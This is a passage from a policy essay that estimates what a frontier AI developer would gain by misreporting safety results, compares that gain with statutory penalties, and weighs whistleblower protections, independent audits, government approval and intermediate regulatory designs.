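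A rough estimate is possible for Anthropic, which has had to publish more about its finances than its rivals, though nothing suggests that it has done this. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualised revenue therefore rose by $16 billion in three months, which means monthly revenue grew by about $444 million each month.

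The rest of the estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Half of this growth comes from new models, so a month without the new model costs $222 million in revenue.
- The company catches up as soon as it releases the model, so it loses only one month's extra revenue.
- It would have kept 41% of that revenue after paying for computing power. This follows from the $1.70 it earned for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

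On these assumptions, the delay costs about $90 million. Using the company's overall operating margin of 11% would lower the estimate to $24 million, but that margin also deducts salaries and research, which the company would pay for during the delay anyway. The $90 million estimate could also be too low, because CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it, in which case the loss is closer to the full $222 million. If customers left for a competitor and the company stayed a month behind for a year, it would lose about twelve times as much.

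OpenAI's recent revenue shortfall suggests that a release can be worth even more. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that the company's annualised revenue at the end of November was about $12 billion below target, largely because of the weak reception of GPT-6.2. That is about $1 billion a month, although the target may have been too optimistic.

The table shows the probability of punishment needed to cancel out a $90 million gain. It includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 tied penalties to the cost of a model's computing power. The table assumes that cost is $1 billion. The older New York figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

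| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York before the 2026 amendment, later violations | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047, first violation (10% of computing cost) | $100 million | 90% |
| EU, 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | 65% |
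| SB 1047, later violations (30% of computing cost) | $300 million | 30% |
| EU, 3% of Anthropic's revenue at the October 2026 rate | $2.4 billion | 4% |

California's attorney general would have to prove about 90 separate violations to take away the gain. The EU's fine could deter a developer, but its size depends heavily on which year's revenue counts, because Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly.

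OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers respond to more than fines, since no fine could have been large enough to justify it. If they responded only to fines, they would hide unwelcome results whenever they could.

### Lawsuits, customers and colleagues

People harmed by an AI model could sue its developer, and a court could award far more than $1 million. But they would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is hard if the attacker also used textbooks and other companies' models. The damage might also exceed what the company could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). If its model helped somebody start an epidemic that cost $10 trillion, the company could cover at most 15%, and much less once its shares had collapsed.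 Insurance may not cover the rest, because some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Reputation is probably a stronger deterrent. CNA reports that more than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. Such customers can afford to investigate a supplier, and they would not want one that lied about safety. But they care most about whether the product works, which may be partly why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. An otherwise excellent model that would help a terrorist might lose few customers until something went wrong.

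Selling shares to the public would add another source of pressure, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus already warns that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety work. But securities law would not help much with a danger that investors didn't expect to cost them money.

Employees are most likely to catch a deliberate lie. SB 53 (text in AGORA) bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

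These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers breaches of SB 53, which include breaches of the developer's own framework, so it may be enough in many cases. Bommasani and colleagues had worried that employees elsewhere might have no protection when a company breaks its own safety policy without breaking any law.

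A lie is also more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, there is about a 5% chance that somebody reports it. If 200 know, the chance is 87%, and at least that many people receive Anthropic's full risk report. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure could be much lower or higher. Sharing the evidence widely inside the company therefore takes little effort and helps guard against lying, though it helps less against a mistake that all 200 people believe.

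### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can correct some mistakes quickly, by tightening a filter or withdrawing the model for every user on the same day. This is much faster than a manufacturer can recall heaters, and it is a point in favour of self-assessment for models that give bad advice or write faulty code.

It doesn't help if somebody has stolen the model, or if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. It also comes too late if nobody notices the problem until a virus is spreading. Bommasani and colleagues warn of potentially irreversible harms and add that people can't protect themselves from AI's effects on society through their own choices, as drivers can by wearing seat belts.

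Developers now judge for themselves the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic itself focused its 2026 policy proposals on these risks because it thinks the harm could be severe and hard to reverse.

### From transparency to approval

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card for each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply and officials could concentrate on deliberate misconduct. The law would also prevent companies from withdrawing what they already published voluntarily. Anthropic called this an interim step while experts worked out standards and better tests, and argued that it would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether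 more regulation was needed.

A year later, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "self-assessment is not enough". It now wants large developers to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. It also wants governments to have some way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would rise with a company's global revenue.

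The California Report recommends "trust but verify", which means that developers publish what they know and outsiders check it. Bommasani and colleagues support this with the history of the tobacco and energy industries. ExxonMobil's researchers, for instance, predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The report concludes that companies can mislead the public even when good evidence exists, so transparency is necessary but not sufficient. It also says verification would benefit careful developers, who could prove that they were careful and might face fewer lawsuits.

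The report did not endorse any bill, and California has so far done more to require disclosure than verification. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

Brundage and colleagues favor independent audits. They argue that transparency can't be enough, because many important details have to stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits.

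They propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the whole company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a good auditor may not be able to tell whether a determined company is lying.

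Auditors can also have the wrong incentives. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors depend on a few large clients. This could be an even bigger problem in frontier AI, where there are only a few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a public body to supervise auditors and finding new ways to pay them. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models and would presumably get more work if audits became compulsory. That is a reason for caution about the conclusion, but the argument is sound regardless of that interest.

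Government approval, as in Senator Schiff's bill, would go furthest. Its supporters can point to medicines, for which the United States began requiring approval only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. With AI, as with drugs, waiting for evidence of harm means that somebody has to suffer it first. Approval also need not be all or nothing, since American pesticide regulators can grant conditional registrations and make exceptions for emergencies.

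The drawbacks of letting an agency block models are delay and the power it gives officials, who might hold up a useful medical model or favour a politically friendly company. Anthropic suggests limiting that power so that the agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, and might have to persuade a court first. The agency could not then block a model just because its staff disagreed with the developer.

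### Do outsiders have the skill, speed and access?

Even supporters of outside checks accept that the checkers are not ready. Brundage and colleagues write that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts, adapt to new kinds of models and keep up with the industry. They therefore want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. But Anthropic concedes that there is no mature group of independent evaluators yet either.

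Lack of access is the weakest part of this objection. Outsiders can't see the evidence because developers control it, but a law can require developers to give them access. Accountants and product testers have handled other companies' secrets for decades.

Lack of skill is a more serious problem, but it affects developers as well as outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand such a new technology or its risks. An outsider can also be useful without knowing everything the developer knows. For example, METR found one of Anthropic's mistakes by asking for more detail about a claim. Anthropic suggests that governments or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, which would help evaluators hire people without depending on any one developer.

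Speed is the hardest part. A review that takes three months may describe a model that the company has already replaced, and by the estimate above, a three-month delay would cost a large developer at least $270 million. Evaluators who had access during development, as the SAFE AI Act would require, could finish much sooner than those who started once the model was ready. But they would also get to know the company's staff well, which could make it harder to deliver bad news.

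### Designs in between

A law could leave most decisions to the developer but change the rules surrounding those decisions. The table sets out five ways to do this, each tried elsewhere in some form.

| Design | Precedent | Condition it helps to meet | Main condition it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold counts as crossed unless the developer publishes reasons why not | EU rule on models with systemic risk | A clear rule, if outsiders set the default | Outsiders can discover errors |
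| A named officer certifies the judgement | Declaration of conformity | A penalty that exceeds the gain, if the officer is personally liable | Outsiders can discover errors |
| An authority may inspect the full file | Technical file for CE marking | Readers who can act | A clear rule |
| Outsiders re-test at random | Norway's visits to importers | Outsiders can discover errors | Harm that can be undone |
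| An outsider decides on the gravest triggers only | Notified bodies for riskier products | Harm that can be undone, by catching some errors before release | A clear rule |

Under the first design, a model that passed a measurable threshold, such as a score on a test chosen by an agency, would need the stricter safeguards unless its developer made a public case against them. The EU already does something similar to decide which models fall under its strictest rules. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer that wants an exception must give the Commission "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Without an official who can reject weak arguments, developers might write vague explanations like those British companies have got away with for years.

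Anthropic proposes that each developer identify the officer responsible for its framework and certify every year that it has complied. Naming an officer is useful mainly against deliberate lies. Chief executives also signed the chemical industry's self-assessments, but their companies cleaned up no faster than others. A signature matters more if the signer could lose her own money or job, but it still won't reveal a badly designed test.

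Inspecting the full file would catch some of those tests. SB 53 requires developers to keep their unredacted documents but doesn't set up routine inspections. An inspector could look for missing results, weak arguments and surveys with badly worded answers, but would be less likely to spot invented data.

Random re-testing deals with that problem. If outsiders repeated the important tests for three in ten releases, and a re-test always exposed a false result, a $300 million penalty would, on average, cancel the $90 million gain from reporting one. With so few developers, an agency might be able to re-test every major release, choosing at random which tests to repeat and who repeats them. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. A re-test after release may still come too late to prevent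 harm.

Because of that limit, the last design takes a few decisions away from the developer. EU law does the same for safety harnesses. A similar rule for AI might let developers determine whether a model is able to give moderate help with hacking, but require an outsider to determine whether it is able to help create a pandemic.

Someone would still have to decide which models need an outside decision. If the developer made that choice, it could avoid an outside decision by concluding that its model was well below the threshold. The test for referring a model should therefore be simple, measurable and set low enough that some harmless models are reviewed unnecessarily. An agency with a few dozen evaluators could not decide every question about every model, but it could probably handle a few referrals a year.
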